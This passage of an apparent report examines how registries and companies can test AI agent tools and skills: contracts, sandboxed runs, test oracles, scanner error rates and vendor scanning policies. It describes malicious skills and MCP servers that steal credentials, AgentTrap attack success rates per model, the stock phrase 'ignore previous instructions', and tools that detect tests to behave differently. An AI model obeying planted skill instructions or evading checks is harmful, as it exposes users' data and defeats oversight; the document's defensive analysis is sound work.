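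Bharti found that rescanning only the servers that have changed most often in the past would save a registry effort but is a poor way to catch changed descriptions. Rescanning the top 5% would have caught only about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions later changed. Few servers had any earlier change to go by, and new servers had no history.

Bharti recommends rescanning a description whenever its hash changes and regularly sweeping every server. Rescanning changed descriptions would take about 39 scans a day for the whole registry, and a weekly sweep of 19,000 servers would take about 2,700 a day. Even at $0.50 each, the cost of a full source-code scan in the 2025 test of AI-Infra-Guard, the sweep would cost about $1,350 a day.

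Expiry dates are a poor way to catch outdated verdicts. Bharti runs a scanner for registry descriptions, and 747 of its 18,543 current verdicts (4%) applied to text that was no longer published, but only 13 of those had passed their expiry date. About half of the 747 had been out of date from the start because the scanner was reading an old copy of the registry.

These are the registry's short descriptions, which are limited to 100 characters, not the tool descriptions that a model reads. To catch attacks like those on postmark-mcp's users, a registry would need to run the same routine on new releases of the code.

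### What a signature shows

A publisher can sign a file with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone holding the secret key signed the file and that it hasn't changed since. It doesn't show that the file is safe or that its results are right. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed version 1.0.16, and the author of the faulty converter could sign the file that contains the line dividing by the exchange rate.

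Signatures do help against impersonation. A user who accepted only files signed by Postmark would have rejected every version of postmark-mcp, including the clean ones. This works only if the user or the client checks who signed the files. Kraishan notes that signing is still largely absent from the MCP ecosystem.

The attacker published one of the Python packages in Zenity Labs' report through an authenticated route that links an upload on PyPI to an automated process on GitHub. The link was real and the source code on display was harmless, but the process uploaded files that the attacker had prepared by hand, and these contained the password-stealing program. Proof of which repository a package came from therefore does not prove that it was built from the code a reviewer can read there.

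### Services that users can't pin

A user of a remote service never receives its code, so there is no file to hash. Kraishan recommends that clients at least record the server's host and warn the user if it changes. But the operator can replace the program at any time without changing the host. About 36% of the version records in Kraishan's census list a remote address.

The user can still repeat old requests and compare the answers. *ProbeID* makes this a regular check by storing a tool's responses to up to 512 requests while the tool is trusted, then resending some or all of them later. Chen and colleagues tested it with an agent working on 16 tasks, after replacing some of its tools with versions that returned altered values. Wrong values reached the agent in 15 tasks without the check and in 9 with it. The remaining errors came from two tools whose stored requests never triggered the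 altered behaviour. The agent succeeded at every task by the benchmark's measure, with or without the check, so its score did not reveal the wrong values.

The check can also reject legitimate changes, and someone then has to record a new set of responses. Live data makes the comparison harder, because a currency converter's answers should change with the exchange rate. Even with a fixed rate, the check would pass the faulty converter as long as it kept wrongly dividing, and reject it once its author corrected the mistake.

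## What would a test of a tool's behaviour have to include?

To find out whether a tool's answers were ever right, a tester needs a safe place to run the tool and a standard from outside the tool to compare its behaviour with.

### Writing a contract

The standard can be a contract, which states what a piece of code must do in terms that a program can check. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on controlling AI agents, credits the idea to Meyer, who in 1992 established the practice of stating a component's obligations and checking that it meets them.

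*Kani* (2026), which describes a checker for programs written in Rust, defines a contract as three parts. Pre is what must be true of the input, Post is how the result must relate to the input, and Mod is the set of things the code may change. For a function f with input x and result r:

if Pre(x) holds and r = f(x), then Post(x, r) holds and everything outside Mod stays the same

A contract for the currency converter might look like this:

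| Part | The converter's contract |
|---|---|
| Valid inputs | An amount of zero or more, and two supported currency codes |
| Required result | The amount multiplied by how much of the second currency one unit of the first buys, rounded to the nearest cent |
| Permitted effects | One request to the exchange-rate service; nothing else changes or leaves the machine |

The required result has to be this specific because code that wrongly divides by the rate might fit a loose description of a converter, but it breaks a contract that requires multiplication. A fuller contract would also state which source to use for the exchange rate, how old the rate may be, and that the tool must return an error for a currency that doesn't exist.

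*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested tools against contracts of this kind. The tools belong to simulated services that researchers use to grade agents, such as an imaginary phone company. A person or a language model turned each tool's description into conditions. A program then copied the service's data before and after calling the tool and compared the two copies.

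One of the phone company's tools adds mobile data to a customer's line. According to its description, the line must be active, so the program tested it by requesting 40 gigabytes for a suspended line. The tool should have returned an error and changed nothing. Instead, it added the data and billed the customer $80. The code contained a check of the line's status, but somebody had disabled it.

Comparing the data before and after a call matters because a tool's own report can be false. In MedAgentBench, a simulated medical records system, a tool returns the message "executed successfully" for each change to a patient's record, but it never writes anything. This simplification is deliberate and explained in the benchmark's paper, but the agents don't see the explanation. The benchmark also uses that message to grade the agents, so some models scored as high as 71% on tasks that involved changing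 records, without changing any.

Bellibatlu and colleagues wrote contracts for all 25 tools that change data in another benchmark, AgentDojo. Five tools broke their contracts. One of them cancels calendar events. According to its description, cancelled events should disappear from the calendar, but other tools still listed them. Three more tools got no verdict because the checker crashed.

The other 17 tools passed, which is only weak evidence that they work. When the researchers planted 51 defects in real benchmark tools, the checker caught 11. It ran on 33 others without reporting a fault, and in 29 of those cases the contract covered the defect but none of the test inputs revealed it. Some of those 29 defects may have had no effect on the tool's behaviour. Even so, choosing inputs that expose a fault seems harder than writing the contract.

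### Running the tool in isolation

A tester should run the tool on a machine that holds nothing valuable and record what it does there. Glama does part of this when it runs open-source servers in virtual machines. It looks for attempts to read login keys, files written outside the server's own folder, connections to hosts that don't appear in the server's code, and requests that contain large amounts of encoded file data.

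Glama labels each finding "malicious" or "risky". It sends servers with malicious findings to an internal review, which can lead to removal from the registry, and shows risky findings on the server's public page. It repeats the analysis for every new commit and reports running more than a million scans in a year.

Glama doesn't publish error rates for these scans or say whether they call the servers' tools. If they don't, a scan could catch a converter that steals login keys at startup but would miss one that steals them only during a conversion. A full test has to call every tool with realistic inputs.

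The test also has to record what the tool sends, not just where it sends it. An email tool can leak a message by adding a hidden recipient while still sending its request to the usual email service.

King and colleagues studied how useful such records are for detecting attacks. A program makes a system call, a request to the operating system, whenever it opens a file, starts another program or connects to a network. The researchers recorded about 3,500 system calls per session in 4,047 agent sessions, along with the agent's transcript and the list of tools it received. They ran each session in its own container, an isolated environment, so that they could match every system call to its session.

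They then gave ten detectors the transcripts and tool lists, the system calls, or both. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random session with an attack a higher score than a random session without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. These are the averages for three kinds of attack:

| Attack | Transcript and tool list | System calls | Both |
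|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly copying passwords into a log | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Planting a misleading reference in text the agent retrieves | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Manipulating the agent's preferences | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

If a tool copies a password into a log, this appears in the system calls but not in the transcript. A misleading reference appears in the transcript but not in the system calls, because it changes only what the agent reads.

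The detectors in the table had trained on, or seen examples of, the kinds of attack they were tested on. On unfamiliar kinds, a standard statistical method called XGBoost scored 0.75 with system calls alone and 0.85 with both types of evidence. A small language model that the researchers had trained on system calls scored highest, at 0.92. Falco, a common set of ready-made security rules for servers, scored 0.57.

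These scores may be somewhat inflated, because King and colleagues used the same records to decide whether an attack had taken effect. Detectors can also learn quirks of the test environment. One scored just 0.66 on sessions from different agent software, mainly because the original agent always wrote temporary files and the new one often didn't.

Even a perfect detector of this kind would pass the faulty converter, which makes the same system calls as a corrected one.

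### Finding out what the right answer is

A test oracle is any means of telling whether an output is correct. For many programs, nobody knows the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort. This difficulty is called the oracle problem (Mughal and Bilal, *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, 2026).

A tester could judge the converter in several ways. These examples assume that a dollar buys 0.90 euros:

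| Test | Correct converter | Faulty converter | Fault caught? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer: 100 dollars gives 90 euros | 90 | 111.11 | Yes |
| Second source: the result is close to a bank's figure of about 90 | 90 | 111.11 | Yes |
| Round trip: converting 100 dollars to euros and back gives 100 dollars | 100 | 100 | No |
| Doubling: 200 dollars gives twice as many euros as 100 | 180, twice 90 | 222.22, twice 111.11 | No |
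| Size: the number of euros is smaller than the number of dollars | 90 is smaller than 100 | 111.11 is larger than 100 | Yes |

The known answer of 90 is right only while the rate is 0.90. If the tester can change the converter's settings, they can point it to a stand-in for the exchange-rate service that always returns 0.90. A rate of exactly 1 would hide the fault, because dividing and multiplying by 1 give the same answer. A stand-in can't reveal problems with the real service, such as a switch from quoting euros per dollar to dollars per euro.

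A second source can reveal such a switch even if the tool's code is private. But two converters that work correctly may differ slightly because they update their rates at different times, so the tester has to allow a margin. With a margin of 1%, the faulty converter's answer still fails easily, but a tool that takes half a percent off every conversion passes.

The second source must also be independent, since two converters that use the same exchange-rate service will share its errors. Mughal and Bilal note that the assumption of independence is weaker for several programs written by one language model than for a program developed separately.

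The round-trip and doubling tests check metamorphic relations, which are rules about how a program's outputs for related inputs should compare, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed this method for programs whose answers are hard to check. For example, confirming that a program has found the shortest route through a large road network is difficult. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. If the program gives two different distances, at least one is wrong, though both could also be wrong when they match.

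The faulty converter passes the doubling test because any converter that multiplies the amount by a fixed number will pass, and dividing by 0.90 is the same as multiplying by about 1.11. It also passes the round-trip test, which only adds the requirement that the return conversion undo the first one.

Chen and colleagues recommend designing such tests around the mistakes typical of each kind of program. Inverting the exchange rate is an obvious mistake for a currency converter, and the size test is meant to catch it. But the size test would still accept a wrong result such as 50 euros for 100 dollars, so it is useful only alongside other tests.

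A language model can also act as the judge. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of oracles that involve language models. Just over half of these oracles reached verdicts without a specification of what the program should do. A model judging the converter this way would still lack today's exchange rate.

Tests that compare related requests work well on search tools. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent live commercial services the same request without a filter, with a valid filter, and with a slightly wrong one. One people-search service expects a company size of 51 to 200 employees to be written as "51,200". It found 28,417 people at vice-president level with that filter, but 160,884 with "51-200", the same number as with no size filter. The service had ignored the incorrectly written filter without reporting an error.

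A tester has to use the real service to discover that it silently discards a filter. Li and colleagues point out that simulated services follow the documentation, and no documentation mentions this behaviour. However, a live service's results can change even when the request doesn't. One search returned 3,216,043 results and then, two requests later, 3,216,042. The researchers therefore sent each unfiltered request twice to measure this variation.

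In their tests, 44 of 61 malformed requests failed silently if the rule they broke appeared only in prose. All 111 requests that broke a machine-readable rule produced an error. But Li and colleagues reached the services through a gateway that checks such rules itself, so this doesn't show that the vendors would have caught all the mistakes. (The researchers work for the company that runs the gateway.)

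### How many tests are enough?

If a tool passes all of n independent tests, the tester can be 95% confident that it gives a wrong answer for less than about 3/n of the inputs it receives. This is because a tool with a failure rate of p passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n. With 300 passes, the limit is 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 passes.

The limit applies only to inputs like those in the sample. After 300 conversions from dollars to euros, the tester knows very little about conversions to yen, and repeating one conversion 300 times is hardly better than doing it once. Ideally, the tester would randomly sample real requests from agents. Unusual cases, such as an amount of zero or a currency without cents, are worth testing too, but deliberately chosen cases don't count towards n.

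The limit also covers only failures that the oracle can detect. More tests help to find rare faults, but they can't make up for a poor oracle. The faulty converter could give 300 wrong answers and pass the doubling test every time, but the known-answer test would catch it on the first attempt.

### Adding an agent

A skill that consists of instructions does nothing until an agent follows them, so testing it requires an agent. MCP servers can run without one, but an agent may call their tools in ways a tester wouldn't think of.

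*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) describes a simple test of this kind. An agent calls each of a server's tools with realistic inputs. A tool passes if it runs without an error and returns real data consistent with its description. This filters out broken servers, but the faulty converter would probably pass because the agent has no correct figure to compare with the converter's answer.

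*AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 91 tasks with malicious skills and 50 with harmless ones. The user always makes an ordinary request, such as to edit a presentation, and any attack is hidden in the skill's instructions, scripts or other files. Ten of the malicious skills came from ClawHub, and the researchers made the other 81 by adding attacks to popular skills. They used fake passwords and harmless destinations for stolen data, and specified in advance what would count as a successful attack.

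| Model | Agent software | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks the agent refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Minimal | 17 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 33 | 56 |
| Claude Haiku | Minimal | 27 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku | Claude Code | 72 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Minimal | 43 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Codex CLI | 64 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Minimal | 75 | 5 |

The same 91 skills produced between 17 and 75 successful attacks, depending on the agent. Better software sometimes led to more successful attacks because it let the agent reach the malicious step. With minimal software, 56 of Claude Haiku's runs were inconclusive, so its low figure there isn't evidence of caution.

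Reading a skill can catch more attacks than running it. If a registry had run each of the 91 malicious skills once with the minimal GPT-5.4-mini agent and looked for harm, it would have caught 43. A language model that only read the files flagged 80, along with two of the 50 harmless skills. The best of the other scanners flagged 50 of the malicious skills. Zhuang and colleagues used their own analysis of likely attacks to write the language model's instructions, which may have given it an advantage.

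Testing with a different agent would have revealed much more. In Claude Code, Sonnet either carried out or refused the attack in 89 of the 91 tasks, so nearly every malicious skill left evidence in the session record. But the researchers already knew what evidence to look for in each task, which a registry would not know when testing a stranger's skill.

### Checking results during use

Retesting after each update can't catch every change to a remote service, so some checks have to run while the agent is working. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) presents SilentGuard, a program that checks each result before the agent can rely on it.

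The researchers first sent requests with plausible mistakes to 15 public research services. Eleven returned a normal-looking but wrong result for at least one mistake. When the researchers misnamed a filter, the chemistry database ChEMBL reported 2,921,148 matches instead of 4,225. Other services ignored a mistyped date or returned fewer records than requested without a warning.

SilentGuard checks counts with a metamorphic relation. Suppose an agent asks a database how many tumour samples passed quality control. SilentGuard also requests the number that did not pass and the total. The first two numbers should add up to the third. If the database ignores the quality filter, all three numbers are the same, so the first two add up to twice the total.

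Dip and colleagues tested seven openly available models on a simulated catalogue of samples with faults of this kind:

| What the agent received | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| The faulty result, with no check | 74.0% |
| The result and a warning that it had failed a check | 70.1% |
| The same warning, and permission to answer that the count "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| No result, because SilentGuard withheld it | 1.7% |

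The agents took in the warnings. Their average stated confidence was 0.43 after a warning, compared with 1.00 in runs without a fault, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. They still gave a number until the researchers told them they didn't have to. Even then, the share of wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59% across models. Without a check, permission to give no number made almost no difference, because the agents had no evidence that anything was wrong.

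Stronger models had the same problem. Three versions of GPT-5.6 gave wrong answers in 59% to 89% of runs without a check, but in no more than 1.4% with SilentGuard.

SilentGuard mostly replaces wrong answers with no answer. In the main experiment, it also reduced correct answers from 16.4% to 2.4%. The researchers devised six new kinds of fault after finishing the program. On these, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, because some of the faults don't break the rule about sums.

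The results were more useful on nine real services, where agents with slightly wrong documentation answered correctly 69.5% of the time with SilentGuard and 3.5% without it. The improvement came from a simpler check that rejects any filter name missing from the service's published list. After a rejection, the agent can look for the right name.

### What is hard to test

Tools that spend money or send messages are risky to test, because each call may have a real effect. Chen and colleagues warned in 1998 against running tests that modify data on a live system. Repeating a call to see whether the answer changes is also dangerous. When Dip and colleagues had a program send every call twice, it repeated a booking, payment or message an average of 2.36 times per run.

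They also looked at 84 operations from 13 public services. They found exact checks for 61 of these, but for none of the five that write data. A tester can sometimes read a record back after changing it, as Bellibatlu and colleagues did in their simulated services. It is much harder to check that an email reached the right person and nobody else.

Some tools need a private account. Glama asks the publishers of remote servers for test accounts so that its scans never touch users' data. But the publisher then controls what Glama sees, and the test service may not run the same code as the real one.

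A check can pass when it should fail if the service's data changes during the test. One of SilentGuard's checks repeats a request with a different filter value and expects a different count, since an unchanged count suggests that the service ignored the filter. In one experiment, four wrong answers passed this check because the live total changed between the two requests.

In specialised fields, the tester may not recognise a wrong answer. Singh and colleagues found that one biology tool's search couldn't distinguish a molecule from a chemically modified version of it, so it returned irrelevant results that a non-biologist might well accept. Language models proposed the possible failures, but two of the researchers had to check 198 test cases by hand to see which failures were real. Experts may also disagree about the right answer, for example on how strongly a set of studies supports a treatment.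 A contract can then require the tool to report the studies accurately, but it can't settle whether the tool's conclusion is right.

A tool's code can also look for signs of a test and behave differently when it finds them.

Test calls needn't cost much for tools that are free to use. Running 300 tests on each of the roughly 362,000 tools that Glama has scored would take about 109 million calls. At one second each, that is less than three and a half years of computing time, which a registry could spread over many machines. Writing the contracts would take far longer, about 90 years of full-time work if each one took a person half an hour.

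Language models could do much of the work of writing contracts. In a small experiment by Bellibatlu and colleagues, models from the same family wrote contracts for the same tools in two sessions, and the two sets of contracts gave the same verdict in 98 of 99 comparisons. But similar models can make the same mistake, so somebody would still have to check that each contract requires the right behaviour.

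## What should follow when a tool passes or is flagged?

Registries don't yet run tests like these on every tool, so they mostly have to act on the results of scanners that are often wrong. How often a flag is wrong depends partly on the scanner and partly on what share of the tools it examines are bad.

### Why most flags can be wrong

When Xiong and Zhang compared ClawHub's language-model scanner with human reviewers, the scanner flagged 61.06% of the skills that needed review and passed 81.28% of those that didn't. Suppose it scans 10,000 tools and 1% of them need review, though nobody knows the true share.

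The scanner flags 61 of the 100 tools that need review. It also flags 18.72% of the other 9,900, or 1,853 tools. Only 3.2% of its flags are therefore right. If 10% of the tools need review, the figures change a lot:

| | 1% need review | 10% need review |
|---|---|---|
| Tools rightly flagged | 61 | 611 |
| Tools wrongly flagged | 1,853 | 1,685 |
| Share of flags that are right | 3.2% | 26.6% |
| Tools that pass but need review | 39 | 389 |
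| Share of passes that need review | 0.5% | 5.0% |

In the study itself, where about 39% of the skills needed review, 67% of the scanner's flags were right.

Even when only 3.2% of flags are right, a flagged tool is roughly three times as likely to need review as one picked at random. At ten minutes each, checking the 1,914 flagged tools takes 319 hours, or about five hours for each tool found to need review. Picking tools at random would take almost 17 hours for each one. The scanner is therefore a reasonable way to decide what to read first, but a flag alone is a poor reason to remove a tool.

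Catching more malicious tools would hardly help, because even if the scanner flagged all 100 of them, only 5.1% of its flags would be correct. At its present sensitivity, the scanner could wrongly flag only about 0.6% of acceptable tools if half of its flags were to be correct. The scanner by Gandhi and colleagues came close to that on one benchmark, with a false-alarm rate of 1.2% and a sensitivity of 91.0%. At those rates, 43% of its flags would be correct if 1% of tools were malicious, though its false-alarm rate could be higher on a real registry.

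### 276 serious findings, none malicious

Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, describe the burden at Workloft, a small firm that uses AI agents. They ran NVIDIA's SkillSpector on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files, some of which the firm had not installed. The scan used only SkillSpector's fixed rules, without a language model, and took less than six minutes.

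SkillSpector produced 276 findings that it rated high or critical, not counting another 5,174 from one rule that reacted to software libraries bundled with two plugins. The firm did not review those 5,174. Alfred and Bob read all 276 and judged none malicious. Seven were accurate. Three concerned settings that the firm keeps broad on purpose, and four concerned older skills that told an agent to read a credentials file directly. The other 269 (97.5%) were false positives, including some from skills that quote "ignore previous instructions" to warn agents against obeying it.

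This is one firm's judgement of its own files, many of which it wrote. If the files contained no malware, every malware warning was false, however good the scanner.

Alfred and Bob therefore also planted ten malicious skills to test the scanner. Blocking anything with a high or critical finding stopped nine of them, but it would also have stopped 41 of the 107 harmless items. The tenth was a JavaScript file that sends the computer's settings to an outside server. The scanner rated this file only medium because it doesn't trace data through JavaScript. With only ten attempts, the true detection rate could be from about 56% to nearly 100%. The firm also wrote the attacks itself, and suspects that one of the nine would have passed with slightly different wording.

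Workloft now runs the scanner before installing any skill, and a person reviews whatever it blocks. A nightly scan raises an alert only for findings that nobody has reviewed yet, so someone has to read each false positive only once.

### Block, warn, review or restrict

A registry or company can respond to a flag in several ways, or restrict every tool without waiting for one. With the 1% assumption, the results would be:

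| Response | The 61 rightly flagged | The 1,853 wrongly flagged | The 39 missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block flagged tools | Nobody can install them | Nobody can install them without an appeal | No effect |
| Warn about flagged tools | Users decide | Users decide, and may learn to ignore warnings | No effect |
| Send flagged tools to a reviewer | A person checks them | A person clears them after a delay | No effect |
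| Limit every tool's permissions | They can do less harm | Some may lose useful features | They can do less harm |

Blocking a tool makes sense when the evidence is strong, such as a match with known malware. Even then, publishers need a way to contest mistakes. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub can lift a hold after confirming a false positive. If ClawHub flags a skill as malicious, its publisher can download the scan results and submit a corrected version.

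ClawHub is more lenient when the evidence is weaker. OpenClaw's *Skills CLI* explains that the installer refuses malicious releases, but for those marked "Review" it prints a link to the audit and continues. This does little harm to honest publishers, but users can easily ignore the link. A company can set a stricter policy that makes the user type a skill's name to continue after a warning. If nobody is there to type it, the installation stops, and automatic installations can't bypass the warning. This helps prevent an agent from installing whatever it finds. But a person who sees dozens of false warnings for every true one may soon type the name without reading anything.

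Xiong and Zhang prefer a queue for human review to an automatic blocklist. They suggest putting skills with signs of privileged actions first, once someone has measured how accurate those signs are. But a queue of flagged tools would not include the 39 that passed. A registry could also review a random sample of passes, but it would have to read about 200 to find one that needed review.

Limiting permissions is the only response in the table that helps with missed tools, because it doesn't depend on the scanner's verdict. If a malicious currency converter can contact only its exchange-rate service and can't read files outside its own folder, its hidden script can't reach the user's login keys, even if the scanner missed it. But an email tool needs to send email, so limits can't remove every danger without making some tools useless. Limits also don't help with the faulty converter, which can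 give wrong answers without any special permissions.

The numbers support limiting every tool by default, blocking a tool when the evidence against it is strong, and having human reviewers check the uncertain cases, starting with the tools that could do the most damage.

### From scan to skill card

ClawHub combines several scanners' results into one verdict before it lists a skill. In May 2026, Koc and colleagues described four stages: scan, evaluation, skill card and signature. The signature stage was only a proposal at the time.

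When a publisher submits a new version, the scanners examine it first. ClawScan, the registry's automated reviewer, then assesses their results along with other evidence, and it can disregard a large number of warnings. In an example from OpenClaw, ClawScan classified a skill with 173 SkillSpector findings as suspicious instead of malicious. SkillSpector's findings alone don't block a skill.

Next, ClawHub produces a skill card, a short document listing who published the skill, what it can do, what ClawScan found and where the skill came from. OpenClaw says ClawHub verifies these facts instead of relying on the publisher's description. But ClawHub can't always establish a skill's origin. According to OpenClaw's *HTTP API*, ClawHub records the source as "unavailable" unless it resolved the GitHub location itself when the skill was published or imported.

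The proposed signature would let users check that their files are the same ones ClawHub reviewed. NVIDIA already signs its own verified skills. In NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills*, developers fix serious findings or record why they accept them, complete the card and then sign the whole folder. This order is sensible because the signature then covers the card too, so users can detect any later change to it.

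NVIDIA also recommends publishing test cases and a benchmark report with each skill, and plans to add standard measures, including how often agents complete their tasks with a skill. These tests are more likely than any other part of either pipeline to reveal wrong answers, but only if they include the correct answers for comparison.

### One badge or separate findings?

ClawHub has changed its scanners since May. By November, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* listed SkillSpector, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard and ClawScan's own analysis as the parts of an audit page. A pass from May and a pass from November may therefore be based on different checks, and a badge with only the word "pass" would not show which checks were used.

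Xiong and Zhang want registries to show which version of a skill was examined, when, and whether the result came from a metadata check, an automated scan or a person. They would also show each scanner's version and scope, and keep missing results as "unknown" instead of counting them as clean. Scorecard's structured results similarly report facts separately. For the faulty converter, a listing of this kind might look like this:

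| Question | Finding | Version | Date | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it contain known malware? | None found | 1.4 | 2 November | All files |
| Does it contact unexpected hosts? | None seen | 1.4 | 2 November | 12 calls in a sandbox |
| Has a person reviewed the code? | No | – | – | – |
| Are its answers right? | Unknown | – | – | Not tested |

ClawHub gives each skill an audit status, which indicates how users should respond to the result, and a separate risk level, which describes how much power the skill has. A skill that publishes posts from a user's account might get "Review" and "Medium" even if it works exactly as described. The statuses "Pending" and "Error" keep unfinished audits from looking like passes. When ClawHub learned that AI-Infra-Guard couldn't inspect compiled Python files, it rejected skills that contained them until Tencent fixed the scanner. This penalized honest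 publishers too, but it was safer than treating uninspected files as clean.

The case for a single score is that somebody has to combine the findings eventually. A busy person choosing a converter is unlikely to study a table, and an agent choosing automatically needs a rule. If the registry doesn't supply one, users may make up a worse one, such as picking the tool with the most stars.

A simple pass-or-fail rule can use individual findings instead of an overall score. By default, SkillSpector fails a skill only if its risk score is above 50, which would have let through four of Workloft's ten planted skills. Workloft's rule of blocking any skill with a serious finding let through one, though a scanner that fails more skills also produces more false alarms.

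OpenClaw's programming interface gives software both a simple answer and the evidence for it. For an exact version of a skill, it returns a decision of "pass" or "fail", the time of the check, the reasons, and each scanner's result. If a scanner has no result, its entry is empty. This is a good compromise, but the decision alone can mislead. In the documentation's sample response, one skill passes although only the static scanner has a result, and another request returns "fail" because the requested version doesn't exist. A program that reads only the decision can't distinguish a missing version from a dangerous one, or tell whether a pass is based on one scanner or three. Adding "unknown" as a third possible decision would help without making the interface much harder to use.

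Users could also set the rule themselves. A company might let its agents automatically install skills that have a low risk level and a complete scan from the past week, and require a person to approve any others. A fixed score from the registry can't reflect how much risk each user is willing to take.

### Who gets the checks?

Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic scans Claude add-ons only for customers on its Enterprise plan, which requires at least 20 seats. Smaller companies on the Team plan can use the same marketplace but have to check the add-ons themselves.

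Anthropic opened the marketplace to Team and Enterprise customers on 24 February 2026, but scanning began on 6 August for Enterprise customers only, according to its *Release notes*. Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* still listed only Enterprise plans in November. Scanning is on by default for Enterprise organisations that had not chosen a setting before 2 October.

Each scan ends in a pass, a warning or a fail. A warning lets members use the skill after acknowledging a banner, while a fail blocks it unless someone with the right permission allows it. That approval applies to one version, and Anthropic scans the next one. The new scan would help against an attack like the one on postmark-mcp's users if it came through a skill.

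Anthropic's scanning for enterprise customers also has gaps. It doesn't cover MCP servers, or skills that an organisation had before turning scanning on. It also excludes organisations with certain privacy arrangements, such as those configured for US health-data rules, although their data may be especially sensitive. According to Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise*, skills uploaded through its API aren't scanned either.

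Novaknown contrasts this with Microsoft's marketplace for the code editor VS Code, which scans every extension for all users. ClawHub also scans its skills for all users, but users can still install unscanned ones. OpenClaw can install skills listed on skills.sh, which it labels "Not scanned by ClawHub", and users can force some skills to install before their scan finishes.

How much protection small teams lose is unclear, because Anthropic's pages give no error rates for its scanner. A small team can run SkillSpector for free, as Workloft did, but someone has to read the findings. According to Novaknown, administrators on the Team plan can't see the files of skills that their colleagues create.

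Anthropic recommends a manual checklist for skills it doesn't scan. One step is to run a skill's scripts in an isolated environment and confirm that the outputs match the skill's description. A reviewer who did this with the faulty converter and knew the exchange rate would find the mistake on the first try. The Enterprise scan would probably miss it, because Anthropic designed the scan to find malicious skills and warns that it won't catch skills that misbehave without being malicious.
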